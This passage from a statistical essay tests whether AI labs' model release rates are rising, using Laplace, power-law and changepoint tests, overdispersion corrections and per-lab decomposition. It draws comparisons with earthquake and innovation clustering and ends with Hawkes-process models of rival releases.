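$$Z=2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{T}{t_i}$$

If the rate is constant, Z follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom and a mean of 2n. Later events contribute smaller logarithms, so a low Z is evidence of a rising rate. Z also gives an estimate of the exponent, β = 2n/Z.

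The best test depends on how the rate rises. According to NIST's *Trend tests*, the Laplace test does best when the rate grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, and the power-law test does best when the rate follows a power law. *Tests for an Increasing Trend in the Intensity of a Poisson Process* (Bain, Engelhardt and Wright, 1983) compared six tests by simulation, using 5,000 artificial histories for each kind of rise. When the rate grew in proportion to elapsed time and the expected number of events was 20, the power-law test detected the rise in 90% of histories and the Laplace test in 86%. Two tests that use only the ranks of successive gaps, to check whether they tend to shorten, detected it in about 54%. Listing shrinking gaps, the usual way to present acceleration, is therefore an inefficient way to look for it.

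Bain and colleagues recommend the power-law test because its power never fell below 91% of the best test's in the cases they tried, while the Laplace test's power fell as low as 83%. But the power-law test has a weakness that matters for AI releases, as a worked example from NIST shows. A machine broke down at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours in a test that ended at 1,500 hours. Breakdowns seem to become rarer, and the power-law test supports this, with Z = 37.2 and a p-value of 1.1%. The Laplace statistic for the same times is only −1.33, with a p-value of 9%.

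Most of the disagreement comes from the first hours. The breakdown at hour 5 alone contributes 11.4 of the 37.2, because the logarithm grows without limit as an event approaches time zero. This sensitivity to early events is reasonable for a machine, which has a real time zero when it is switched on. Segreto's clock starts on the day GPT-4 and Claude came out, so those two releases have t = 0 and would make Z infinite. Dropping them and spreading the other releases evenly within each year gives a Z of about 75, compared with 130 expected at a constant rate, and a β of about 1.7. The result still depends on the arbitrary choice of March 2023 as the starting point, so the Laplace test is better for release dates.

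Both tests can also combine several processes. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, adds up the Z values of several machines, each with its own constant rate. Applied to labs instead of machines, the test would allow some labs to release models more often than others.

### Estimating a doubling time

A small p-value doesn't reveal how fast the rate is rising. Poisson regression estimates that directly. In its log-linear form, the logarithm of the rate is a straight line in time, so the expected count in period i is

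$$\mu_i=E_i\,e^{a+bt_i}$$

Here Eᵢ is the length of the period and tᵢ is its midpoint. Including Eᵢ accounts for partial years such as 2026. The computer finds the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable. The rate doubles every (ln 2)/b years. Testing whether b is zero is closely related to the Laplace test, so the two give almost the same answer here.

For Segreto's four counts, b is 0.60 per year with a standard error of 0.145, so the rate grows by about 83% a year. The estimated doubling time is 14 months, with a 95% interval of 9 to 26 months, which is consistent with Segreto's summary that the gap halves roughly every year. Leaving out the three releases that mark the ends of the window shortens the estimate to about 13 months.

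The model fits well. It predicts 6, 14, 25 and 21 releases for the four periods, compared with the actual 8, 12, 24 and 23. But four counts are weak evidence about the shape of the curve, and many other smooth rises would fit just as well.

The interval matters most for forecasts. The 2026 rate would have to double about 3.1 more times to reach one release a day. At 14 months per doubling, that would happen in late 2029, in line with Segreto's extrapolation. The ends of the interval give dates from autumn 2028 to early 2033, assuming that the percentage growth rate stays constant.

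### A single jump at an unknown date

The rate might also have jumped once and then stayed at its new level. If we suspect a particular date τ before looking at the data, such as the release date of a new coding tool, the two-period test is enough. If we instead estimate τ from the data, we need a changepoint test.

For each candidate date, we can compare how well two separate rates explain the releases with how well one rate does. With n₁ releases before τ and n₂ after it, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

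$$L(\tau)=2\left[n_1\ln\frac{n_1}{\tau}+n_2\ln\frac{n_2}{T-\tau}-n\ln\frac{n}{T}\right]$$

If the rate never changed, L for a date chosen in advance exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A changepoint test takes the largest L over all candidate dates, which exceeds 3.84 much more often. If we search the middle 70% of the window, this happens more than a third of the time even when the rate is constant. To keep false alarms at 5%, we have to raise the threshold to nearly 9. Searching up to the edges would require an even higher threshold, because a period of a few days can have an extreme rate by luck.

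Loader (1992), in *A Log-Linear Model for a Poisson Process Change Point*, notes that the standard theory for such statistics fails when the date of the change is unknown, and derives an approximate significance level to use instead. The theory fails because, if the rate never changed, there is no true date to estimate.

Segreto's yearly totals allow three candidate dates for a jump in the rate. L is 6.2 for the end of 2023, 15.9 for the end of 2024 and 13.2 for the end of 2025. The p-value for 15.9 is 0.00007 if we chose the date beforehand, and about 0.002 if we searched the middle 70% of the window for it. Correcting for the search makes the p-value about 30 times larger, though it is still small. The same correction applies to the bottom row of the two-period table, because that row splits the data at the end of 2024, where the cumulative curve visibly bends.

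The standard example for changepoint tests is a list of 191 British coal-mining disasters, each with at least ten deaths, between March 1851 and March 1962. The disasters averaged 3.1 a year up to 1891 and 0.9 a year afterwards. L for a change at the end of 1891 is about 70, which is very strong evidence that the rate fell. *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process* (Akman and Raftery, 1986) uses these data to illustrate its estimates of the date of a change and the rates before and after it.

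It is less clear why the rate fell, and how suddenly. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) recounts a historical analysis by Raftery and Akman that placed an abrupt drop around 1887–1895 and linked it to falling labour productivity and the founding of the Miners' Federation in 1889. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) instead fitted three levels, of 3.25, 1.15 and 0.27 disasters a year. The second drop, in 1947, has a fairly definite date. A changepoint model always returns a date, even for a change that took a decade, but the first drop is so hard to place that it looks more like a gradual decline.

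This problem also affects AI releases. Loader used likelihood ratios to decide whether a series is best described by a jump, a smooth trend or both. On Segreto's counts, a smooth exponential rise improves on a constant rate by 19.1, compared with 15.9 for the best jump, and it doesn't require choosing a date. That slightly favours gradual growth, but exact release dates could reverse the order. The counts therefore don't justify saying that releases "took off" at the start of 2025, or looking for one event that caused it.

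### When releases come in clumps

Every p-value so far assumes that the events are independent. In a Poisson process, the variance of counts in equal periods equals their mean. Real counts often vary more, which statisticians call overdispersion. The simplest measure is the dispersion ratio, the variance of the counts divided by their mean.

LMMarketCap lists 22, 10, 20, 21, 36, 13, 17, 34, 36, 59 and 34 new models for the eleven months from December 2025 to October 2026. The mean is 27.5 and the variance is 198, so the dispersion ratio is 7.2. Growth over the year explains part of this dispersion, since a rising rate spreads the counts out even when releases are independent. The ratio around a fitted exponential trend is still 4.0.

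LLM Gateway's *AI models released in 2024* has 49 entries, with monthly counts that range from none in February to 11 in September. The variance of these counts is 2.2 times their mean. If releases were independent and came at a constant rate, the chance of a year this uneven would be about 1%.

One cause is easy to see in the lists themselves. On October 26, 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra, and LMMarketCap added four rows for it: the model, its Pro version, and a batch-priced copy of each. If launches follow a Poisson process and each one adds K rows, the dispersion ratio of the rows is

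$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}}=\frac{E[K^2]}{E[K]}$$

With four rows for every launch, the ratio is exactly 4, even if the launches are independent. LLM Gateway similarly lists Claude 3.5 Haiku twice in October 2024, once with its date and once without. Counting each same-day family once, as Segreto does, removes most of this effect.

Other causes remain after merging. *Negative binomial regression* divides them into two kinds: differences in the underlying rate that the statistical model leaves out, such as busy and quiet seasons, and contagion, in which one event makes another more likely. Contagion would occur if labs released models in response to rivals' launches. The dispersion ratio can't distinguish between these causes.

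One common remedy is quasi-Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance is φ times the mean, estimates φ from the data and multiplies every standard error by √φ. The estimated growth rate doesn't change. For LMMarketCap's counts, ordinary Poisson regression gives a doubling time of 6.6 months, with an interval of 5 to 10 months. With φ = 4.0, the interval widens to 4 to 22 months. Even that is too narrow, because eleven months of data give only a rough estimate of φ.

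Negative binomial regression assumes instead that the rate itself fluctuates at random around the trend. The variance is then

$$\mu+\alpha\mu^2$$

The extra variation grows faster than the mean, so a Poisson model overstates the reliability of months with high expected counts more than that of months with low ones. For LMMarketCap, α is roughly 0.11, which means the rate differs from the trend by about a third in a typical month. When expected counts are similar across months, the two remedies give similar results.

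To allow for clustering in Segreto's list, we can divide its Laplace statistic of 4.2 by √φ, where φ is the dispersion ratio. The result is 2.8 if φ is 2.2, as in LLM Gateway's list, and 2.1 if φ is 4.0. The trend would stop being significant in a two-sided test only if φ exceeded about 4.5, which is unlikely in a list of flagships that counts each family once per day. But even a φ of 2.2 would widen the interval for the doubling time from 9–26 months to 8–46 months.

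The Lewis–Robinson test uses a different correction. It divides the Laplace statistic by the ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their mean, which is about one for a Poisson process and higher when events cluster. Without a correction like this, the Laplace test often gives a false positive when events cluster but their rate has no trend.

### Noticing a cluster first and testing it afterwards

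Between December 2004 and March 2011, earthquakes of magnitude 8.8 or more struck Sumatra, Chile and Japan, and geologists began to ask whether the world had entered a period of greater risk. *Are megaquakes clustered?* (2012) reports that some analyses found clustering, while others found the pattern consistent with chance. The debate was largely about the effect of noticing the cluster before testing it, which is also a problem with busy release weeks.

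*Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes* (Michael, 2011) applied three classes of tests to earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above since 1900. The tests did not rule out a constant rate of earthquakes plus local aftershocks.

Shearer and Stark (2012), in *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased*, measured how much a test's result depends on whether the period was chosen before or after seeing the data. They first removed any earthquake that followed a larger one within three years and 1,000 km, so that aftershocks would not count as separate events. This left 75 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in about 112 years, nine of them in the 2,269 days up to the Japanese earthquake of March 2011. At a constant rate, about four would be expected in that many days, and the chance of nine or more in a period chosen in advance is under 3%. But the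 chance that at least one 2,269-day period in the record contains nine or more is about 85%.

They then generated 1,000 artificial catalogues with no built-in clustering and searched each one for the most surprising cluster, as an analyst might, varying the minimum magnitude from 8.0 to 9.0 and the number of earthquakes in a cluster from 2 to 15. In 74% of the catalogues, that cluster had a nominal p-value below 5%, and in 30% it was below 1%.

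An analyst of AI releases has at least as many choices, since the window, the test and the counting rule can all vary. The British Geological Survey's *Is Earthquake Activity Increasing?* points out that people notice clusters but not the gaps between them, and forget earlier clusters. An analyst should therefore choose the test and the counting rule before looking at the data. An analyst who has already looked can still simulate the whole search, as Shearer and Stark did, and compare the best result from the real data with the best results from random data.

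A failure to reject the null hypothesis can depend on a few events and on the choice of test. Shearer and Stark calculated that three more earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or above in the following year would have given a p-value of 0.9% in a test based on the dispersion ratio, but 16% in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the dates with an even spread. The two tests detect different departures from a constant rate, so trying both and reporting the smaller p-value would be another form of searching. A follow-up, *Recurrence Statistics of Great Earthquakes* (2013), estimated the chance of a random sequence matching the variability of the record at about 1 in 300, but concluded that this evidence was too weak to show that great earthquakes are linked.

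Shearer and Stark also based their conclusion partly on physics, because they could find no plausible mechanism that would raise the rate of the largest earthquakes worldwide without also raising the rate of smaller ones. But several ordinary mechanisms could raise the rate of AI releases, including more labs and more money. We should therefore be more willing to accept a moderately small p-value as evidence that the release rate has risen than as evidence that the rate of the largest earthquakes has.

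### Do innovations cluster?

Economists have run these tests on dates of invention and innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1930s that major innovations drive long waves of economic growth. Later writers turned this into the claim that basic innovations arrive in clusters, roughly fifty years apart. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, doubts that Schumpeter himself believed this version, but economists could test it against lists of dated innovations.

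The early tests had several of the faults described above. Silverberg objects that most of the researchers did not recognize the Poisson process as the null hypothesis, and that one pair used tests designed for normally distributed data. The same pair divided history into periods based on a dating of the long waves. Such a split can pick out stretches that were busy or quiet by chance, and the difference between them can then be mistaken for a finding. The lists of innovations were also contentious, because experts had to judge which innovations were basic and when each one occurred.

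Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, combined earlier lists of innovations into a new series, counting each innovation once and using its earliest date. They fitted Poisson regressions with increasingly flexible trends, then negative binomial versions, which allow counts to vary more than a Poisson model does. A negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted significantly better than any Poisson model of the same or higher order. So the rate of innovation had changed over time, and innovations bunched together more than independent events would.

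But the bunching had no pattern that could support the theory. Silverberg reports that tests found no sign of regular cycles or of one busy period making another more likely. *Breaking the Waves* gives several definitions of clustering, and the data supported only the weakest, overdispersion. In an earlier study, Silverberg and Lehnert had found a significant exponential trend of between 0.5% and 1% a year, a doubling time of roughly 70 to 140 years. Removing the trend reduced the overdispersion considerably but did not eliminate it.

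For AI releases, it helps to fit the trend first, so that growth isn't mistaken for clustering. Allowing for overdispersion then keeps random clusters from being counted as growth. It makes sense to test whether one release triggers another only after both steps.

More flexible models can still give different results. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) fitted a Poisson regression with repeating waves to annual counts of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976 and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. A model with five adjustable cycle lengths has many ways to fit random bunching. The 213 years of data would also cover only about three and a half of the 61-year cycles.

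## Is each lab releasing faster, or are there more labs?

The industry's release rate is the sum of the labs' rates, so it can rise even if no lab speeds up. 新智元 counted at least 28 flagship models released by ten Chinese labs from the start of 2026 to September 22, or about one every nine days. But the average lab released one about every three months.

If lab j releases a model every gⱼ days on average, its rate is 1/gⱼ, and the average gap in the pooled stream of m labs is

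$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{g_1}+\frac{1}{g_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{g_m}}$$

If four labs each release a model every 45 days, the average gap between releases across all labs is 11.3 days. If four more labs join at the same pace, that gap halves to 5.6 days. A trend test on the pooled dates will correctly show that the industry's rate has risen, although no lab has changed its pace. This is a composition effect, a change in the total caused by a change in which labs are included.

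Overall growth can also speed up without new entrants, as the faster-growing labs come to make up more of the total. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this effect in AI revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, overall growth went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in 2026, although each company stayed on its own trend. Growth in total releases would speed up in the same way if some labs' release rates grew steadily faster than others'.

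### Splitting the rise

The number of releases equals the number of active labs times the average number of releases per active lab. We can calculate both factors for Segreto's seven labs from Epoch AI's table, using the main counting rule, which merges a lab's releases within a week.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to August 13 | Laplace statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1.6 |
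| Google | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Moonshot AI | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| All seven | 11 | 25 | 38 | 33 | 3.7 |

From 2023 to 2025, the total number of releases grew 3.5-fold. The number of active labs rose by a factor of 1.4, from five to seven, and releases per active lab rose by a factor of 2.5, from 2.2 to 5.4. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in active labs accounts for about a quarter of the growth.

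This method oversimplifies the rise from 2025 to 2026 because it counts a lab as fully active from its first release. The number of active labs stayed at seven, so the method attributes the whole rise to faster labs. The five labs that had already released a model in 2023 went from 32 releases in 2025 to an annual pace of 41 in 2026, a rate ratio of only 1.3, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.2. xAI and Moonshot AI together went from 6 to a pace of 13, which accounts for almost half of the rise.

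The last column of the table tests for a trend within each lab. Cook and Lawless (2013), in *Concepts and Tests for Trend in Recurrent Event Processes*, describe a model in which each process has its own base rate αⱼ and all of them share a trend β:

$$\lambda_j(t)=\alpha_j e^{\beta t}$$

To remove the effect of new entrants, we can follow each lab from its first release in the table and test whether its later releases cluster towards the end of the period. All seven labs show some tendency to do this, but only the statistics for Google and Anthropic exceed the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64. The combined statistic is 3.7, with a p-value of about 1 in 10,000. Leaving out the two releases on the table's last day lowers it to 3.4. Labs have therefore sped up on average, provided that Epoch AI's table covers their early releases as well as their recent ones.

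The separate base rates matter when an analyst compares gaps across labs, such as every lab's second gap with every lab's tenth. Only prolific labs reach a tenth gap, so the later gaps are shorter even if no lab's rate has changed. Cook and Lawless simulated 1,000 individuals with constant but unequal rates and an average of one event each. When the rates differed moderately, a model that omitted the differences estimated that each event raised the rate of further events by about 22%, although the true effect was zero.

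The lab figures in Segreto's analysis contradict its claim that the industry trend is "largely a composition effect". Between 2024 and 2026, the industry's average gap between releases shrank by a factor of 3.6, from 29 days to 8. Anthropic's shrank by a factor of 4.0 and OpenAI's by 2.9, so new labs account for little of the change. The number of labs does explain why the industry's average gap is 8 days when no single lab releases nearly that often.

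Segreto also points out that adding Alibaba, Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax would further shorten the industry's gaps between releases. But this would happen in every year those labs were active, so it would create a false acceleration only if they entered the market, or first appeared in the records, partway through the period.

### Why pooled releases look random

Many pooled schedules approach a Poisson process, even if each one is regular, as long as the schedules are independent and each contributes a vanishing share of the combined rate. This result is called the Palm–Khintchine theorem.

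Eight labs are enough to come close. Suppose each releases a model exactly every 45 days, with starting dates chosen at random. Just after one lab's release, the next release of each of the other seven is equally likely to fall anywhere in the coming 45 days. The chance that none of them arrives within t days is

$$P(\text{gap}>t)=\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^7$$

For the average gap of 5.6 days, this gives 39%, compared with 37% for an exponential distribution. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, measures how irregular the gaps are. It is 1 for an exponential distribution and 0 for perfectly regular events. Each lab in the example has a coefficient of 0, but the pooled gaps have a coefficient of 0.88. With a few dozen gaps, we couldn't distinguish that from the value of 1 for an exponential distribution.

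We therefore can't infer how a single lab behaves from exponential gaps in the pooled stream. Such gaps also don't guarantee that counts over long periods vary as much as Poisson counts. In the example, every 45-day period contains exactly eight releases, whereas a Poisson count with a mean of eight has a standard deviation of almost three.

For independent streams, the dispersion ratio of pooled counts over long periods approaches the rate-weighted average of the streams' squared coefficients of variation. If labs keep regular schedules and ignore one another, Poisson tests on pooled counts therefore reject the null hypothesis too rarely. If labs respond to one another's launches, the resulting clustering makes the tests reject it more often.

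### Gaps within one lab

For a single lab, a renewal process is a better null hypothesis than a Poisson process because it has no trend but allows releases to be regular or erratic. The gaps between releases are independent draws from one distribution, which can have any shape. A Poisson process with a constant rate is the special case in which that distribution is exponential.

The Weibull distribution is a common choice for the gaps, because one number, k, controls their regularity:

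$$P(\text{gap}>t)=e^{-(t/\eta)^k}$$

Here η sets the time scale. When k is 1, the distribution is exponential. When k is above 1, a release becomes more likely the longer the lab has gone without one, as we would expect if each model takes time to build. A k of 1.5 gives a coefficient of variation of 0.68. When k is below 1, releases come in bursts with long waits in between. A k of 0.75 gives a coefficient of variation of 1.35.

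Erratic gaps lead the Laplace test to find false trends, and regular gaps lead it to miss real ones. The Lewis–Robinson test corrects both errors by dividing the Laplace statistic U by the estimated coefficient of variation, γ̂:

$$LR=\frac{U}{\hat\gamma}$$

*Testing for a Monotone Trend in a Modulated Renewal Process* (Lewis and Robinson, 1973) proposed the correction because the Laplace test kept indicating trends. A program for analysing point processes stopped whenever U lay beyond ±1.96. This almost always happened, so most users bypassed the stop. To gauge the problem, Lewis and Robinson divided a record of 2,771 earthquakes in California and Nevada into six sections. They had no particular reason to expect a trend in any section, but U ranged from −11.7 to 9.9 and lay beyond ±1.96 in all six.

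Dividing by the coefficient of variation, which was between 1.25 and 1.8, brought only two of the six sections back within the limits. The correction assumes the gaps are independent, but in earthquake records short gaps tend to follow short gaps. A lab that releases several sizes of a model over a few weeks and then releases nothing for a while could cause the same problem, which is one reason to merge releases that belong together.

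### The gap that hasn't ended

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list the launches of Opus 5.5 on September 22, Sonnet 5.5 on September 28 and Haiku 5.5 on October 7. The last three completed gaps between launches were 21, 6 and 9 days, an average of 12. Anthropic then went 30 days without a launch before the notes end on November 6, but a list of completed gaps omits those days.

Statisticians call an unfinished gap censored. Dropping it makes a lab appear to accelerate, because a gap that begins near the end of the record is counted only if it is short, while earlier gaps have had time to finish. Suppose a lab's gaps are exponentially distributed with a constant average of 60 days, and one of its releases comes 30 days before the record ends. The next release has a 39% chance of arriving in time to be counted, and when it does, the gap averages only 14 days.

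The simplest remedy is to estimate the average gap by dividing the whole length of the record by the number of releases. Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2019), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, extend the Lewis–Robinson test to records that end on a fixed date. For a record of length T with n completed gaps xᵢ and an unfinished gap c, one of their estimates of the mean and variance is

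$$\tilde\mu=\frac{T}{n},\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2+c^2\right)-\tilde\mu^2$$

A Weibull fit can also include the unfinished gap. Each completed gap contributes the probability density at its length to the likelihood, and the unfinished gap contributes the probability of lasting at least as long as it already has. Ignoring an incomplete gap at the start of the record matters less, because it loses some information but doesn't bias the result, as Kvaløy and Lindqvist note from earlier work.

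### Lab by lab

Segreto gives the average gap between releases for each of the two leading labs, using the same flagship rule as the industry count. Anthropic's gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026 up to mid-July. OpenAI's fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35 over the same periods. Segreto describes this as "a clean halving".

Anthropic's figures match its release dates only if we leave out the gaps that cross New Year, which lasted 125 and 73 days. The 2024 average then comes from only two gaps, of 108 and 124 days. Dividing the days in each period by the number of releases gives averages of 122, 61 and 33 days. These are all longer than the original figures, but they still roughly halve each year.

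Anthropic launched five more models between July 24 and October 7, 2026. That makes 11 in the first 310 days of the year, or one every 28 days, so its pace rose again, but by less than before. OpenAI has not become faster since Segreto's count ended. Its four launches from GPT-5.6 on July 9 to GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 were an average of 36 days apart.

The analyses disagree about Google. Segreto found that the average gap between its releases widened in 2026, while SwiftAlerts described its pace as nearly flat through 2025 and then much faster in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's table supports Segreto, with 12 releases in 2025 and a pace of about 10 a year up to mid-August 2026. But Google sped up later in the year, with three Flash updates between July 21 and September 2 and four Gemini 4 models by November 23, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported the launch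 of the latest, Neon. That is seven releases in about four months if each name counts as one.

This sensitivity makes forecasts for single labs very uncertain. Segreto extends each lab's own trend and projects that Anthropic will be releasing a model every day around 2031 and OpenAI in 2033. Google would reach that rate in 2029 if its fast year is typical, but would never reach it if 2026 is typical.

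A lab can also release models more often by adding product lines, even if no single line speeds up. 新智元 reported that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second, and illustrated this with the dates of Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But those releases were 57 and 60 days apart. Much of the faster pace in the second half came from models outside the Opus line.

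Over a longer period, the Opus line did speed up. Anthropic had five launch days in the year to November 6, 2025, and twelve in the following year. Four of the seven extra launch days came from Opus, which went from two launches to six. Two came from Fable, a line that didn't exist before June 2026. The seventh arose because Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shared a launch day in the first year, while no models shared one in the second. Sonnet had three launches in each year and Haiku had one. The last three Haiku models arrived almost exactly a year apart, in October 2024, 2025 and 2026.

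### A test on Anthropic's dates

Anthropic's record is long enough to test separately. The test period runs from March 14, 2023, when the first Claude came out, to November 6, 2026. The dates come from Epoch AI up to July 2025 and from Anthropic after that, except that for Claude 3 we use its launch date of March 4, 2024, instead of Epoch AI's February 29. Under the main counting rule, there were 22 releases after the first, counting the Claude 3 family as one release and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 together as another.

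The gaps between these releases, in days, are 119, 29, 104, 104, 108, 124, 125, 87, 75, 55, 16, 40, 73, 12, 58, 42, 12, 21, 24, 39, 21 and 15, followed by the unfinished gap of 30. The average release date falls in late July 2025, 201 days after the middle of the window. Under a constant-rate Poisson process, the standard deviation of that average would be 82 days, so the Laplace statistic is 2.4, with a one-sided p-value of 0.7%. If we had ended the window on October 7 and still counted that day's release, the statistic would have been 2.7.

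The gaps between Anthropic's releases, including the unfinished one, have a coefficient of variation of 0.62. The releases are therefore more regular than a Poisson process, and the Lewis–Robinson statistic rises to 3.9. This is probably still too low, because the trend itself makes the gaps more unequal, which raises the coefficient and lowers the statistic. Kvaløy and Lindqvist discuss an estimate based on differences between neighbouring gaps, which a trend affects less, but they avoid it because it was worse at keeping false alarms near 5% in their simulations.

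The normal approximation gives a p-value of about 1 in 20,000 for 3.9, but it isn't reliable that far out with only 22 gaps. Cook and Lawless recommend a permutation test when there are few events. In a renewal process, every order of the gaps is equally likely, so the p-value is the share of orders that would place the releases at least as late in the window as the real order does, which is about 1 in 3,000.

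We chose Anthropic partly because it looked like the clearest case of acceleration among the seven labs. A simple correction for this choice multiplies the p-value by seven, which gives about 0.2%, so Anthropic's release rate has almost certainly risen. Its estimated doubling time is about 16 months, close to the 14 months estimated for the industry from Segreto's counts.

### Did some labs accelerate and others not?

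In June 2026, Mollick wrote that releases were becoming more frequent at Anthropic and OpenAI "but not for any other labs". SwiftAlerts counted flagships and major versions at five labs and concluded that only two of the five labs' lines bend upwards.

| Lab | Releases since early 2023 | In the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |
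| Meta | 7 | 0 |

According to SwiftAlerts, Anthropic's annual release rate roughly tripled over the period and OpenAI's more than doubled, but both labs had few releases. Anthropic had 7 in the first ten quarters and 6 in the last four, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.14 under a constant-rate Poisson process. The p-value for OpenAI is 0.18. Even if all five labs had constant rates, we would expect about half of the lines to end steeper than they began.

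Testing each lab separately wouldn't settle the claim anyway. If one lab's p-value were 4% and another's 20%, only the first would pass the usual threshold, but the difference between their trends could easily be chance. We need to test that difference directly, by adding a term to the model for the labs that supposedly accelerated:

$$\lambda_j(t)=\alpha_j e^{(\beta+\delta G_j)t}$$

Gⱼ is 1 for Anthropic and OpenAI and 0 for the others, so δ measures how much faster the two labs' rates grew than the others'. If δ is zero, all the labs share one trend, even if some release far more models than others.

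The test compares only two periods, so it needs no model fitting. SwiftAlerts counted 44 releases, 24 from Anthropic and OpenAI and 20 from the other three labs. Of the 17 releases in the last four quarters, 11 came from Anthropic and OpenAI. If both groups had the same trend, those 17 would be a random draw from the 44, and the chance of 11 or more coming from these two labs would be 22%. The ratio of the later release rate to the earlier one is about twice as high for Anthropic and OpenAI as for the other three, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 7 times.

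Even 22% is too favourable to the claim if Mollick picked the two labs after seeing who was releasing the most. Five labs form ten pairs, and one pair will always seem to have accelerated most. A chi-square test of whether the five trends differ at all avoids choosing a pair, and it gives a p-value of about 0.25. Most of the variation comes from Meta's zero, which leaves out Muse Spark. Adding that model raises the p-value to about 0.5.

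Exact dates support the same conclusion. In Epoch AI's table, measuring each lab from its first release, the release rate grew by roughly 50% a year for Anthropic and OpenAI together, and by about the same for Google, Meta and DeepSeek. These estimates are so uncertain that either group could have grown considerably faster than the other, so they don't rule out Mollick's claim. But they do mean that the apparent split between two accelerating labs and three steady ones depends on SwiftAlerts' counting rule.

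A pattern that someone has already noticed is best tested on data from after they described it. Mollick named the labs on June 19, 2026. Under the main counting rule, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 10 releases earlier that year, and the other three labs had 6. From June 20 to August 13, Anthropic and OpenAI had 3 and the others had 6. These nine later releases are far too few to refute the claim, but they are the only ones in the table that could not have influenced the choice of labs.

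## Do releases trigger rival releases?

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex "within minutes of each other", according to a news roundup by the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). In the first three days of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models. On September 21, xAI released Grok 4.7 and Xiaomi released MiMo v2.6. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna "around an hour later" (Willison, *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna*, 2026).

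Reporters described these launches as a contest. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called the February pair "dueling models". Riley's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (2026) presented OpenAI's September launch as a response to Anthropic's. If labs do release models in response to one another, their releases are not independent, and a trend test that assumes independence will too often indicate a trend where none exists.

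Two shared launch days in a year are weak evidence that releases trigger rival releases. Anthropic had 11 launches and OpenAI about nine in the 222 weekdays between January 1 and November 6, 2026. If each lab chose its weekdays without regard to the other, we would expect 11 × 9 / 222, or about 0.45, shared days, and the chance of two or more would be about 7%. The 7% figure overstates the evidence, because we calculated it only after noticing the two days, and because seven labs form 21 pairs, any of which could have shared launch days.

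When OpenAI and Anthropic release models on the same day, the closeness of the times adds little evidence that one release triggered the other. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, so if both announce during the working morning, their announcements will often fall within an hour of each other.

An hour is too short to train, test and price a model, so GPT-6 Sol and Luna must have been ready before Anthropic's announcement. The announcement could at most have affected the day or hour of their release. In February the gap was a few minutes, so a reaction to the announcement itself is unlikely, although either lab could have heard about the other's plans. Releasing a finished model earlier changes its date but not the year's total. A release count also leaves out price cuts that labs make on existing models in response to a rival.

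### A rate that depends on past releases

The standard model of events that trigger further events is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. Its rate is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t} n\beta\,e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}$$

The baseline rate μ covers releases that no earlier release triggered. Each release at time tᵢ immediately raises the rate by nβ. This increase falls to 37% of its initial size after 1/β days, called the memory time, and to 5% after three memory times. The area under each increase is the branching ratio n, the average number of further releases that one release directly triggers.

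We can draw the same process as a set of family trees. Baseline releases arrive as a Poisson process, and each may trigger other releases, its "children", which may trigger more. Rizoiu and colleagues give an example with nine events. The first starts a family of six, counting itself, the seventh starts a family of two, and the ninth has no children. Three events therefore come from the baseline and six from triggering, so each event triggered 6/9, or 0.67, others on average. In a long record with n below one, the share of triggered events also equals n.

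A baseline release has n children on average, n² grandchildren and so on, so the average size of its family, including itself, is

$$1+n+n^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-n}$$

The long-run average rate is therefore μ/(1 − n). With n = 0.3, each baseline release leads to an average of 1.43 releases, including itself. If releases came every 8 days on average, the labs' own schedules alone would produce one every 11.4 days.

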